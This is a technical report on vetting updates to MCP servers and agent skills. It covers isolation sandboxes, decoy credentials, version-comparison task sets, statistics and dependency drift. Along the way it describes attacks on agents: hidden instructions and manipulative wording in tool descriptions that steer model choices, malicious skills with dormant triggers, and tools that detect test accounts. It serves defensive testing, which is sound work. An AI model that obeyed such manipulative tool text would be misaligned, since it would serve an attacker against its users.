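Reading the code cannot establish that a suspected flaw has any effect. Semgrep's false alarms in the study by Zha and colleagues included dangerous functions that no input could reach, or that other code kept within safe limits. Running the program settles such cases, as it did when Docker's engineer reproduced the fault in nginx-exporter. The two methods work best together. VIPER-MCP first traces a path through the code, then uses it to choose what to try on the running server. Without the step that links each path to a particular tool, VIPER-MCP missed 34.6% of flawed servers, up from 7.7%.

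Stacklok's *Inside Dockyard*, from May 2026, describes a catalogue that takes packages from npm and similar sources and starts each MCP server before publishing it. The server gets a fake API key, and Cisco's mcp-scanner lists its tools and looks for hidden instructions and dangerous combinations. A finding graded high or above blocks publication, which is a stricter rule than Docker's. But the scanner doesn't call the tools to test what they do, so it would not have detected the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp. The fake key would probably have stopped that server from starting.

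Dockyard also shows how a false alarm can weaken later checks. The scanner flagged the words "You MUST call" in the tool descriptions of Context7, a server that supplies programming documentation. Stacklok's staff judged the phrase a legitimate instruction for using the service and recorded an exception with their reasons. Because the exception applies to the type of finding rather than the exact wording, it could also let through a later version whose description is a real attempt to manipulate the model, unless somebody reviews the exception at each update.

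Neither catalogue can hold back an update to a remote server, and Stacklok says the remote servers it lists do not get the same guarantees. A customer can check such an update only by calling the server's tools and observing what they do.

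## Running a candidate in isolation: evaluation sandboxes and test identities

Calling an unapproved server's tools is itself a risk, so the tester does it in a test environment. Boomi, which makes software for connecting business systems, sells a test environment as part of its MCP Gateway, the layer between a company's agents and their servers. Boomi got the feature by acquiring another company, Lunar.dev. Friedrich and Ryan (2026) announced the acquisition in July in *Lunar.dev Acquisition Strengthens AI Governance for Boomi Customers*.

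### Boomi's sandbox, from connection to approval

Boomi's *MCP evaluation sandbox* describes how an administrator connects a server to an environment with no link to production, calls the server's tools, and looks at the responses, input schemas and data handling. Credentials come from the company's secret manager, which already stores its passwords and tokens. Boomi advises using short-lived credentials and mock or anonymised data.

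The administrator can also send the sandbox's traffic through another Boomi product, the LLM Gateway, to look for data leaks, slow responses and errors. The administrator can also use the gateway to try out an access rule or a rate limit before enforcing it on live agents. A server that passes goes into the company's own registry, where approved teams can use it.

According to Boomi's *Risk scoring*, the sandbox also has a language model rate each tool from 0 to 100 and give a reason. The catalogue has a quicker score, calculated from the kind of action (listing things weighs 1, destroying them 100), the tool's category and warning signs in its description. The quick score measures how much harm a tool could do, which is useful for a first approval but of little use for judging an update. Versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp showed agents the same tool definition, so they would have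 received the same quick score. The language model's score might have differed if the model was given the code or the traffic, but Boomi does not explain what evidence the model uses.

The procedure covers a server's first admission. Boomi tells administrators to test "new or third-party MCP servers" before production but does not describe repeating the test when an approved server changes, though administrators could do so. Lunar.dev's *Organizational Catalog* explains that the catalogue displays the date of each server's latest analysis, so an administrator can look for servers with a newer release. The first analysis is itself optional. If another part of the gateway detects a new version, someone still has to send it to the sandbox and run the approved version beside it.

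### What Microsoft does when an approved server changes

In February, Microsoft (2026) described how it governs MCP servers inside the company. A server's owner first declares what its tools do, what data they touch, how callers log in and where the server runs. Reviewers compare this declaration, which Microsoft calls a contract, with the server's files. They then connect to the server as an agent would and save its tool definitions. They try to manipulate the model through the tools, check that destructive actions prompt the user for consent, and confirm that the server can reach only approved hosts.

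After approval, the contract is still used to detect changes. When an agent connects, its client compares the current tool definitions with the approved ones, and a difference triggers a new review. Microsoft describes a graded response that blocks destructive actions but still allows reading, so a reworded description does not have to stop everyone's work.

Microsoft does not make clear how much of this is in operation. It describes automatic re-review as current practice, but it describes the pause on high-risk actions as part of the "ideal state" in one passage and says in another that clients "should" pause them. It is still "working toward" logging every call from end to end. It gives no figures for how many changes it has caught or how long a re-review takes.

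Microsoft's process is better suited to updates than Boomi's because a change in a tool's metadata, such as its description, triggers a review. But an update that altered only the code, as postmark-mcp's did, would not trigger one, and the list of approved hosts would not have helped in that case either. For a local server, a company could cover such updates by also triggering a review whenever the release number or the hash of the files changes. For a remote server, the company can check neither, so it would have to repeat the test on a schedule.

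Microsoft's customers do not get this process automatically. Microsoft's guidance for them lists three ways a server can enter an organisation: Microsoft activates it in a catalogue, an outside vendor publishes it, or an internal team builds it. None of these requires a security review by default. Microsoft 365 Copilot now also accepts changes to an MCP server's tools while an agent is running, without anyone republishing the agent, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*.

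### What each layer of isolation stops

Isolation has several layers, and a sandbox can be strong in one and open in another.

| Layer | What the tester sets up | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process or container | A container or virtual machine with limits on memory and time | Interfering with other programs; running on after the test | Harm done through a permitted file or connection |
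| File system | Only the folders the test needs, read-only where possible | Reading private keys; changing start-up files | Secrets held in environment variables |
| Network | A short list of permitted hosts | Reaching live systems; sending data to a new host | Data sent to a permitted host |
| Data | Invented records only | Exposure of real information | Costs, and messages to real people |

Containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, advises evaluators to use a more secure sandbox as the model becomes more capable and the stakes of the test rise. An update from an unknown publisher that runs shell commands probably needs its own virtual machine, unlike an update to a calculator.

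*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents SandScope, a scanner that can set several of these limits at once for tools in WebAssembly. Programs in this portable format can access their surroundings only where the tester allows it. SandScope grants access to one data folder and selected environment variables, and blocks network connections by default. Most existing servers are not available in WebAssembly, so SandScope runs them as ordinary programs. The researchers advise running those inside a separate sandbox, such as Docker.

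Most of this protection disappears when the server is remote, because a container on the tester's side confines only the client. The tester can still control what the server receives, so protection depends almost entirely on the data and account used in the test.

The environment also needs to be reset between runs. Otherwise, a file left by the baseline could change what the candidate does, and the tester would blame the update. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of how MCP servers misuse access to files, reset its environment between test cases.

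### Building a test identity

An update to an MCP server that reads a company's calendar and books meeting rooms, for example, should be tested with a new account rather than the tester's own. Every calendar log entry under that account then belongs to the test, and the tester can close the account without disturbing anyone. SOCRadar's *Dry-Run & Staging Before Production* recommends separate tokens for agents on trial. Giving the baseline and the candidate their own tokens, with identical rights, also makes their requests easy to tell apart.

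A token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "read calendar" or "create bookings". A sensible starting point is the scopes that the baseline uses. The token should work only with the calendar service, so that a thief can't use it elsewhere, and should expire soon after the run, so that a tool that saves it can't use it later.

The calendar should contain invented people and meetings. Boomi also allows anonymised data, but even without names, a real calendar's owner can still be identified from a combination of appointments, such as a board meeting every Monday and a dental appointment on the 14th. The invented records should include some of the complications of real ones, such as recurring meetings, several time zones and a private appointment. Every email address in them should belong to a domain that the tester controls, so that stray invitations don't reach outsiders.

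The account also needs a limit on calls and spending, because a faulty update may repeat the same paid request all night. Microsoft uses rate limits and budgets to contain damage and to reveal runaway loops. If the tester sets the limit slightly above what the baseline needs, a candidate that reaches it is using more than the baseline, which is worth investigating.

Finally, the tester can plant decoys. *InferD* (2026), a system of fake AI services for studying attackers, uses honeytokens, which it defines as "credentials whose only purpose is to be stolen". For the room-booking server, the tester might put a fake cloud key in an environment variable and a fake SSH key, the kind used to log in to other computers, in the usual folder. The server doesn't need to read either. Each decoy needs a unique value so that the tester can tell where a leaked one came from. For this reason, Tan and colleagues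 use separate markers for environment variables, files and tool inputs.

A decoy key can raise an alarm in two ways. A monitor may find its value in the tool's output or outgoing traffic, or the service that supposedly issued the key may report an attempt to use it. The second alarm comes only if the key gets out and the thief tries it, which can be weeks after the test. The deployment of *InferD* confirmed that a decoy produces no such signal until then. In a sandbox with a closed network, the key never gets out, so the tester depends on the monitor.

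Monitors also have limits. SandScope can recognise a marker after a tool has split it up or rewritten it in one of a few simple encodings, but not after the tool has encrypted or compressed it. A match also doesn't always mean theft. In one of the servers that Tan and colleagues examined, a tool for inspecting the environment returned the environment marker to the agent. Another server had only repeated the tester's own input in an error message.

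### How a refused request becomes evidence

A good sandbox records each request it refuses, along with the task under way at the time and the rule that blocked it. In the room-booking example, the tester asks both versions to book a room for four people on Tuesday at ten, using a token with the two scopes that the baseline needs:

| Request | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Allowed | Allowed |
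| Create a booking | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the address book | Never requested | Refused: scope missing |
| Result | Room booked | Room booked |

The updated tool's request for access to the address book was refused and the booking still succeeded, so someone who looked only at the result would see no difference from the old version. The request could come from a new feature that suggests guests, a list of scopes that the developer copied without thinking, or an attempt to collect addresses. The release notes or the code around the call may show which. Whatever the reason, the booking didn't need that access, so the company has grounds to withhold the scope from live agents even if it accepts the update.

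A refusal means little unless permitted requests succeed in the same environment. If the candidate's token had expired, all its requests would have failed, including the one for the address book. *My Credentials, Please* pairs each malicious request with a harmless one as a control.

Some refused requests are not malicious. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that writes a file and also reports the file's size to a metrics module, although its description does not mention the reporting. This may be acceptable for an open-source project, but it could leak information about a confidential one. In a closed sandbox, the file would appear as expected, and a blocked connection might be the only sign of the reporting. Tan and colleagues found a real case in which a desktop tool tried to contact an outside host that supports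 web browsers, although the tool did not seem from its description to use the network.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for malicious skills that counts blocked actions as evidence. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 carries out the safe parts of a skill in a container for up to five minutes. It skips dangerous steps and records each command and the reason for skipping it. The detector gives full weight to behaviour it observed, and 85% to a dangerous command that the agent blocked and the detector can trace to the skill's own files. It gives a security remark that it can't trace to anything 45% weight, with a low ceiling, because an agent may write that it refused to send a password when the skill never asked for one.

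The researchers tested the detector on 80 malicious skills and 60 presumed harmless ones, giving the same language models different evidence:

| Evidence | Malicious skills found (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Text and files of the skill | 54 | 21 |
| The same, with the sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| The same, with the sandbox record and a pattern search | 68 | 5 |

The largest benefit was fewer false alarms. The record includes both completed and blocked actions, so the experiment does not show how much the blocked ones contributed. It also tested whole skills, not updates. Unlike this detector, a tester with a baseline can compare two versions. If both make the same refused request, the update probably did not cause it.

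### How much access to give the candidate

Tight restrictions protect the tester, but they can keep the candidate from running the code being tested. When Tan and colleagues tried to scan 91 repositories automatically, only 35 completed a basic session. Nineteen failed to build, 31 failed to start or to establish an MCP connection, and six failed during a call or ran out of time. Missing credentials were one of several causes. The researchers then made more varied calls to the servers that worked. They were able to run 33 of the 35 again, and 12 of those returned at least one planted marker.

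Even these deeper calls did not include tools whose names or descriptions suggested writing, deleting or running something. That is prudent with a stranger's code, but a similarly cautious tester might skip a function that sends email, and postmark-mcp's hidden blind copy was in such a function.

Short tests can also miss malicious behaviour. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran 4,287 suspicious skills in containers with fake API and SSH keys, calling each skill several times with a limit of 60 seconds. They confirmed 157 as malicious. Of 413 unconfirmed skills they then examined, 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired within the minute, and another 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. A dormant trigger doesn't prove that a skill is malicious, but a minute without malicious behaviour in a sandbox is weak evidence that it is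 safe.

An account with the same rights as a live agent reaches more of the code. It can also delete more, spend more and write to more people, and if the test account shares a workspace with real ones, it may reach their data. The tester can avoid much of this danger by widening the rights in steps while keeping the data synthetic throughout:

1. Start the candidate with no network and no credentials. This exposes start-up behaviour and, if the server starts, changed tool definitions.
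2. Add the baseline's reading scopes, with access only to the service the tool needs.
3. Add the baseline's writing scopes, in an account that the tester can erase and restore.
4. Grant the rights that the candidate requested and the sandbox refused, one at a time, with invented records and decoys behind each.
5. Give the candidate all the rights it would have in live use, in a separate workspace with no real users.

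The tester runs both versions at each step, resets the environment between runs, and stops at the first behaviour that nobody can explain. Adding one right at a time makes it easier to tell which right led to the new behaviour. In the room-booking example, step 4 would give the candidate an address book of invented people, each with an email address at the tester's domain. If their names appear only as suggested guests, the feature probably does only what it appears to do. If the candidate uploads the whole list, the tester has found the problem without exposing any real person's details.

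How many steps a tool needs depends on what it will be able to do. A tool that only reads public weather data needs only the first two. A tool that sends email or makes payments should go through all five, because its most harmful functions need the widest rights. Some services offer no separate workspace, which may make step 5 too dangerous. In that case, the company can withhold the untested right from live agents or require a person to approve each call that uses it.

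Planning to keep the tightest restrictions permanently is not a good reason to skip the later steps, because the restrictions may not last. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox without network access, as soon as these get in the way of their work. The tool would then run with permissions that nobody had tested it with.

### Simulated services, shared staging and request-level isolation

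The room-booking server also needs a calendar to connect to. The simplest option is a simulated service, a small program that returns prepared answers. It takes few resources, can't harm anything, and can produce failures on demand, which Lunar.dev lists among the uses of its sandbox. Signadot's *How to Test MCP Servers* argues that simulations are a poor basis for approving a server because they reproduce only what their author imagined the real service does. They miss changes in the real service's data format, side effects the author didn't know about, and permissions that behave differently with the real login system. The difference in permissions matters for test identities, because a simulated calendar that accepts any token would have returned the address book, and the tester would not have seen the refusal that served as evidence.

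A staging copy is a full set of the company's real services, kept apart from production for testing. It corrects those errors but creates another when several people share it. If a colleague's test has already booked the same room for Tuesday at ten, the candidate's booking fails, and the failure looks like a fault in the update. Testers can take turns, but then they have to wait.

Signadot isolates tests at the level of individual requests. Only the candidate runs as a new copy, alongside the existing staging services. Test requests carry a key, and a router sends requests with the key to the candidate and all others to the approved version. The candidate uses the real staging services but writes to separate sections of the databases and message queues. Signadot says hundreds of such tests can run on one cluster, a group of machines that work as a single system.

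Signadot sells this arrangement, and its guide doesn't measure how many faults each approach finds, but the argument against simulations is familiar in software testing and does not depend on the product. For checking updates, the arrangement is weaker on safety. The guide mainly addresses companies testing changes to their own servers. The routing key separates one test's requests from another's, but it does not limit what the candidate's code may contact, so a malicious update could explore the staging services around it. An outsider's update should therefore pass the first steps against simulated services in a closed sandbox before it enters staging, where it still needs its own network rules and a test identity.

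Request-level isolation also covers only the services a company runs itself. For an outside email or payment provider, the tester depends on whatever test mode the provider offers, such as Postmark's sandbox servers.

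## Comparing old and new versions on representative agent tasks

Once the candidate can run safely, the tester has to choose which tasks to run. Suppose a company's agent manages bug reports through an issue tracker, and the tracker's MCP server has an update. In the baseline, the priority field accepts "low", "normal", "high" or "urgent". In the candidate, it accepts a whole number, which the tool definition describes only as "priority level, 1 to 4". The developers meant 1 to be the most urgent. They changed their own tests to send numbers, and every test passes.

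The agent can still assume that 4 is the highest priority and file a server outage as low priority, which the candidate accepts without an error. Or it may follow a company skill written for the old version and send the word "urgent", which the candidate rejects.

### What unit tests leave out

A unit test calls one function with arguments a programmer chose and checks the result. No model takes part, so the test can't show whether a model will call the tool or what arguments it will pass. Some projects therefore add tests that use a model. For example, astro-tools' *Eval suite* describes both kinds of test for a server that does orbital calculations. Unit tests check the numbers, and about 30 prompts, run on every proposed change, check whether a model calls the right tool with the right arguments.

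*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the wording of a tool's description alone can affect whether a model uses it. The researchers took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each of which a single tool could answer, and gave the model two copies of that tool with different descriptions. Models tend to favour whichever tool is listed first. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The researchers therefore ran every request in both orders, for a total of 516 cases.

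They then added one sentence to one copy's description, saying it was the most effective function for the purpose and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. Combining several edits raised the ratio of edited to original use above 11 to 1 for both models. Yet GPT-4.1 handled 78.9% of the requests correctly, close to its 81.0% with identical descriptions, so a tester who recorded only success would have noticed little change.

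The effect also depended on the model. The sentence "This function is maintained" made GPT-4.1 almost five times as likely to use the edited copy but had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B's choice. A company that changes its agent's model therefore has reason to rerun its tests even if no tool has changed.

Both models are old, but later work suggests the same thing. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,831 MCP servers and introduced typical defects into tool descriptions. The models' choices shifted most when a description explained the tool's purpose poorly or didn't match what the tool did. Among servers that did the same job, models picked the one with a well-written description 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%.

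Few agents have two identical tools, so an ordinary update will rarely have effects this large. But a change to one tool can still affect how often the agent calls the others. With a livelier description of the tracker's search function, the agent could start using it for questions that it used to answer from the company wiki. The tester should therefore load every tool the live agent has, including those that haven't changed.

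A tool's description can affect even tasks in which the agent never uses the tool. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, ran agents with and without skills on the same office tasks. A skill's short description stays in the model's context whether or not the agent opens the skill. In 81 cases, an agent with skills failed a question about financial documents that it had answered correctly without them. The researchers attributed 14 of these failures to the descriptions of skills that the agent had not opened.

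### Building the task set

GitHub tests its own MCP server with requests in ordinary language, each paired with the tool and arguments that its engineers expect. GitHub's *Measuring what matters* gives the example of a question about how many issues a project received in April 2025, which should lead to a call to list_issues with a start date of 1 April. GitHub acknowledges that it has too few examples for each tool and that it tests only single calls, without executing them. Live agents usually make more than one call. The tasks in Liu and colleagues' *MCPEvol-Bench* needed an average of more than four calls across nearly four servers.

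A company that already uses the tool can start from its own records:

1. Sample real requests at random, say from the last three months. They have to come from the agent's log, because the server's log may be too thin. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends that servers log a hash of each input, which is good for privacy, but nobody can turn a hash back into a request.

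2. Remove private data. Invented names and customers replace the real ones, consistently, so that a request about "the Hartmann bug" still matches an issue in the test account. The awkward features should stay: misspellings, a pasted error message, a sentence that changes language halfway. A second person should check the result, since free text hides personal details in odd places.

3. Weight by frequency. If 10% of live requests set a priority, so should 10% of the main set.

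4. Add rare tasks with high stakes, such as deleting a project or making a private issue public. A random sample will probably miss them. A request that occurs once in a thousand has an 82% chance of being absent from a sample of 200.

5. Add tasks that should not use the tool. "What is priority inversion?" is a question about programming, and an agent that searches the tracker for it has misread the tool's purpose. "Draft a bug report, but don't file it" is a harder case.

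For the issue tracker, the result might look like this:

| Kind of request | Share of live requests | Tasks in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Find or summarise issues | 55% | 110 |
| Comment or change status | 20% | 40 |
| Create an issue without a priority | 15% | 30 |
| Set or change a priority | 10% | 20 |
| Delete, close in bulk, make public | Under 0.1% | 15, scored separately |
| Should not use the tracker | – | 25, scored separately |

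The last two rows need separate scores because they would distort the average, and because a single wrong deletion may justify rejecting the update.

GitHub gives an example in which a model confuses two tools. The test has ten requests meant for list_issues and ten meant for search_issues, and the model calls list_issues for all ten of the first group and three of the second. Recall for list_issues, the share of requests meant for it that led the model to call it, is 10 out of 10. Precision, the share of calls to it that were correct, is 10 out of 13, or 77%. A test with only requests meant for list_issues would have missed the three errors.

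Testers should choose extra tasks to suit the kind of update. Liu and colleagues found that added or modified tools hurt agents most, while removing redundant tools or parameters made almost no difference. When an update changes defaults, some tasks should leave out optional fields. Kim and Kang sent a call that omitted the setting for public network access to two successive test releases of Microsoft's Azure MCP server. The older release requested a service with public access enabled, while the newer one requested a service with public access disabled. A tester whose tasks always specified the setting would have missed this change.

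One task should also be in progress when the tool is updated. Kim and Kang held 12 calls at a permission prompt while they changed a test tool's default. All 12 then ran with the new default, although the model had written them for the old one.

### What to record

The table below shows how the request "Mark issue 214 as urgent" could turn out. The token counts are invented.

| What to record | Baseline | Candidate: agent follows the old skill | Candidate: agent misreads the scale |
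|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Value sent as priority | "urgent" | "urgent", then 1 | 4 |
| Reply to the agent | Updated | Error, then updated | Updated |
| Priority in the tracker | Urgent | Urgent | Low |
| Requests denied | None | None | None |
| Hosts contacted | Tracker | Tracker | Tracker |
| Tokens used | 3,000 | 4,400 | 3,000 |

In the right-hand column, the agent will report success, and the server's reply supports that report. The mistake appears only in the tracker's own record, so the tester should check for success there.

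In the middle column, the task succeeds but takes an extra call and nearly 50% more tokens. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns* recommends returning structured errors so the model can decide whether to retry. This is sensible, but a capable model will then work around many breakages by itself, and they will show up only in the record of calls and costs. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a statistical test that combines several measures of behaviour, partly to detect when an agent has switched to a slower series of tools but still produces correct answers.

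GitHub also checks whether the model invented an argument, omitted an expected or required one, or sent a value that differs from the expected one. Comparing exact values works well when only the wording of a definition has changed. Here it would mark correct calls to the candidate as wrong, because the right value has changed from "urgent" to 1. The tester has to write new expected values for the candidate or judge by the state of the tracker.

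The test environment's logs record denied requests and contacted hosts. Both stay the same in this example, as they should for a change of format.

Automatic grading needs checking too. Tank and Nama had to re-grade 226 results because their spreadsheet grader could not calculate some modern formulas and had marked correct answers as failures. An update that changes the form of an answer can cause the same kind of grading error, which makes the new version look worse than it is.

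### Why one run is not enough

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Although nothing had changed between runs, the best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most likely next word every time, did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and a small early difference could lead to an entirely different solution.

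A tester who runs each version once and sees success fall from 90% to 86% has learned very little. Testers should run each task several times on each version, preferably alternating between versions, so that a slow hour at the model's provider affects both.

Running each task several times also measures consistency, which an average score can hide. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer every variant in a family correctly four times in a row, and the same five models averaged 86%.

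If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 0.97¹⁶ of the time, or 61%. The actual figure is much higher because the errors cluster in a few families that a model gets wrong repeatedly, while it answers most families correctly every time. The questions involved no tools, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, so the percentages are weak evidence about an issue tracker. But errors would probably cluster there too, with the candidate failing repeatedly on the priority tasks while searches kept working.

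Because of this clustering, testers usually learn more from a new task than from the tenth repeat of an old one. They can easily create new tasks by varying existing ones. For example, users might request the same change by saying "Mark it urgent", "this is a P1" or "drop everything for 214", and the agent may translate only two of these into the right number.

### How many runs a comparison needs

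Suppose the baseline succeeds in 90% of runs and the tester wants to notice a fall to 85%. By the usual conventions, the test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should have an 80% chance (its "power") of noticing the fall if it is real. If the two versions run on separate sets of tasks, each needs about

7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680 runs.

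The 7.85 follows from the two conventions. The bracket (0.2175) measures how much single results vary, and 0.05 is the size of the fall. Because the formula squares the fall, larger falls are far easier to detect, and a drop to 80% takes only about 200 runs per version. *AgentAssay* uses a similar formula for a one-sided test, which checks only whether the candidate is worse. That reduces the 680 to about 540.

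Running the same tasks on both versions saves more. Differences in task difficulty then affect both versions alike, so only the tasks whose result changes matter. If the candidate breaks 7% of the tasks and repairs 2%, success still falls by five points, but 0.09, the share of tasks that changed, replaces the 0.2175 in the formula. About 280 tasks are then enough, each run once on each version. The saving depends on the results mostly agreeing. If success on one version didn't help predict success on the other, pairing would save nothing.

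*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating the number of runs beforehand and using McNemar's test for paired pass-or-fail results. An example from Tank and Nama shows how the test works. On 94 questions, an agent given one set of skills solved ten that it had failed without them and failed two that it had solved. If the skills made no difference, each of those 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as ten to two, in either direction, would then occur in 158 of 4,096 possible outcomes, or 3.9%.

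The paired results also show the tester which tasks newly fail. In another of Tank and Nama's comparisons, skills raised success on 392 spreadsheet tasks only from 63.3% to 64.3%, but this small net change included 45 newly solved tasks and 41 newly failed ones. Over all their comparisons, they counted 553 gains and 324 losses. They ran each task only once per condition, so some of these changes are chance, and a tester should rerun every newly failed task several times before blaming the update.

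For the issue tracker, it makes sense to look at each kind of request separately. Suppose the baseline succeeds on 90% of tasks of every kind, and the candidate lowers the success rate on priority tasks to 40% but leaves the rest unchanged. Priority tasks are a tenth of the set, so overall success falls from 90% to 85%, a drop that takes 680 unpaired runs to detect. Fewer than 20 runs per version would be enough to detect the drop on priority tasks alone.

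Making more comparisons also produces more false alarms, because each one could show a difference by chance. Of Tank and Nama's 18 comparisons, five were significant at the usual 5% level, but only three remained so after a correction for the number of comparisons. A tester can check a suspicious result more easily than a researcher can, by running another batch of the tasks involved.

### What a clean record proves

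Some faults are too rare to affect the success rate. If a fault occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that it never occurs in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the fault's rate after n runs without it. The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 clean runs, a fault could still occur 1% of the time. If each run stands for one call, that is about 100 faults in 10,000 live calls. The tester would need 3,000 clean runs to bring that figure down to 10.

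The runs also have to be independent. Thirty tasks run ten times each make 300 runs, but if the fault depends on the task, they count as only 30 independent tests, and the bound is nearer 10%.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, applied the same rule to skills from two marketplaces. Their scanner had judged 5,971 skills benign. They drew 140 of these at random, read every file and found no missed threats, which puts the scanner's miss rate among the 5,971 below about 2.1%, or 3/140. A 2.1% miss rate would still mean about 125 missed threats. The bound holds because the 140 were drawn at random and so can represent the rest, provided the readers themselves missed nothing.

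Test runs do not stand for live use in this way if a fault depends on circumstances that the tests leave out:

- A date. If the tester makes all 300 runs on one Tuesday afternoon, they cover one date. A mistake in handling deadlines on the last day of the month will not appear.
- A particular user. The test identity has its own name, role and history, and no number of runs will turn it into the finance director's account.
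- Real data. The invented projects may all have four priority levels, while one important customer has defined six.
- Signs of a test. A tool may be able to recognise a test account, as postmark-mcp could have done from the settings it requested.

In each case the fault's rate can be zero in the tests and close to 100% for the people it affects. After 300,000 clean runs, the formula would put the rate at no more than one in 100,000, which would be wrong for these people. More runs of the same kind don't help. To catch accidental faults, the tester can change the clock, use several roles, and copy the structure of unusual projects without their contents. If the code's author chose the condition to hide the fault, the tester can only guess what the condition is, and reading the code works better.

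### What studies of running tools have found

Several groups ran large numbers of skills or servers in 2026. *Exposed by Design* (2026) covers full dynamic tests of 414 MCP servers on the public internet, which led to 68 registered vulnerabilities. Nobody knows how many flaws those servers contained, so this is a count of discoveries and not a detection rate. The studies of skills allow somewhat closer estimates:

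| Study | What ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 malicious and 60 presumed harmless skills | Found 79% of the malicious skills with the sandbox record, and 85% after adding a pattern search |
| Liu and colleagues, on malicious skills | 4,287 suspicious skills | 762 raised an alarm; reviewers confirmed 157 |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,306 skills, not selected for suspicion, mostly one run each | Running them flagged 44 as threats; reading them flagged 303; 11 were in both groups |

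Only Truong-Le and colleagues worked with skills labelled in advance, so theirs is the only detection rate in the strict sense. It describes known samples, none of them written to evade this detector. Running the skills in a sandbox did not catch more harmful ones than Cisco's scanner, which only reads a skill's files. The scanner caught 73 of the 80 harmful skills, but it also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones, compared with five when the detector used the sandbox record. The researchers ran each skill once, so it is unclear whether a second run would have caught any they missed.

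Someone still has to judge the alarms a sandbox raises. In the study by Liu and colleagues, only about one alarm in five led to a confirmed malicious skill. Most of the others came from legitimate tools whose work resembles an attack, such as password managers and security-testing programs.

Pandey and colleagues, whose company makes the scanner they used, provide the best evidence of how little a single run covers. Half of the skills contained something that could run shell commands, but the sandbox recorded a shell in only 518 cases, about one in twelve. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 84% received the same verdict. There was little overlap between what they flagged by reading the skills and by running them. This result is harder to interpret because neither method's flags are proven threats, but it suggests that a tester who drops one method will lose most of what that method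 flags.

None of the three skill studies compared an old version with a new one, and a baseline would have helped. Pandey and colleagues also made control runs for a smaller group of skills, and the testing agent itself ran shell commands in every control run, so a shell command in the log was not evidence about the skill. In a comparison of versions, the baseline run serves as the control.

Comparing runs of the old and new versions can't reveal changes in code that neither run executes. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills that contain a setup script for changing the agent's permanent configuration. Nothing else in those skills refers to the script, so the sandbox never ran it. If an update added such a script, both versions would behave identically on every task, but comparing the files in the two packages would reveal it.

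## Corelight's measurement of pinned servers: when the tested version is not the one that runs

A test result is useful only if live agents run the same copy of the tool that the tester ran. In November 2026, the network-security company Corelight published evidence that they may not, even when the configuration names one fixed release. James Lagermann, a director there, had found that an MCP server in the company's lab ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration.

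Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that 23 of the server's 69 packages changed version in that time. They included the cryptography library, the library for JSON Web Tokens (signed tokens that many services use for logins) and the MCP software development kit. The server's own version number stayed the same.

The server ran on an administrator's workstation. In one week, the MCP servers on that machine made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall and the system that collects security alerts. Code in any dependency runs with the same access as the server that loads it.

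### Why the pin did not hold the packages

The coding assistants on the workstation started their servers with uvx, which runs Python packages roughly as npx runs JavaScript ones. Each configuration entry specified an exact release, version or commit, and uvx ran that one.

The pin did not cover the dependencies. A Python package declares which versions of them it can work with, often as a range, and its developers may also keep a lock file. For one community server, uvx followed the declared dependencies and skipped the project's lock file, although that file had hashes. It therefore chose versions for roughly 60 packages afresh from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. With invented version numbers, the effect looks like this:

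| Package | Declared by the server | Lock file | Built on Monday | Rebuilt on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server, pinned to 2.4.0 | – | 2.4.0 | 2.4.0 | 2.4.0 |
| Cryptography library | 44 or later | 44.0.1 | 46.0.3 | 46.0.4 |
| Token library | 2.8 or later | 2.9.0 | 2.10.1 | 2.11.0 |

A test of the server on Monday would not cover the copy that ran on Thursday, and neither copy matches the one the developers locked.

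Most launches did not trigger a rebuild. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, usually from a stored environment. But the store held 19 builds of the same release and commit, about one every two days.

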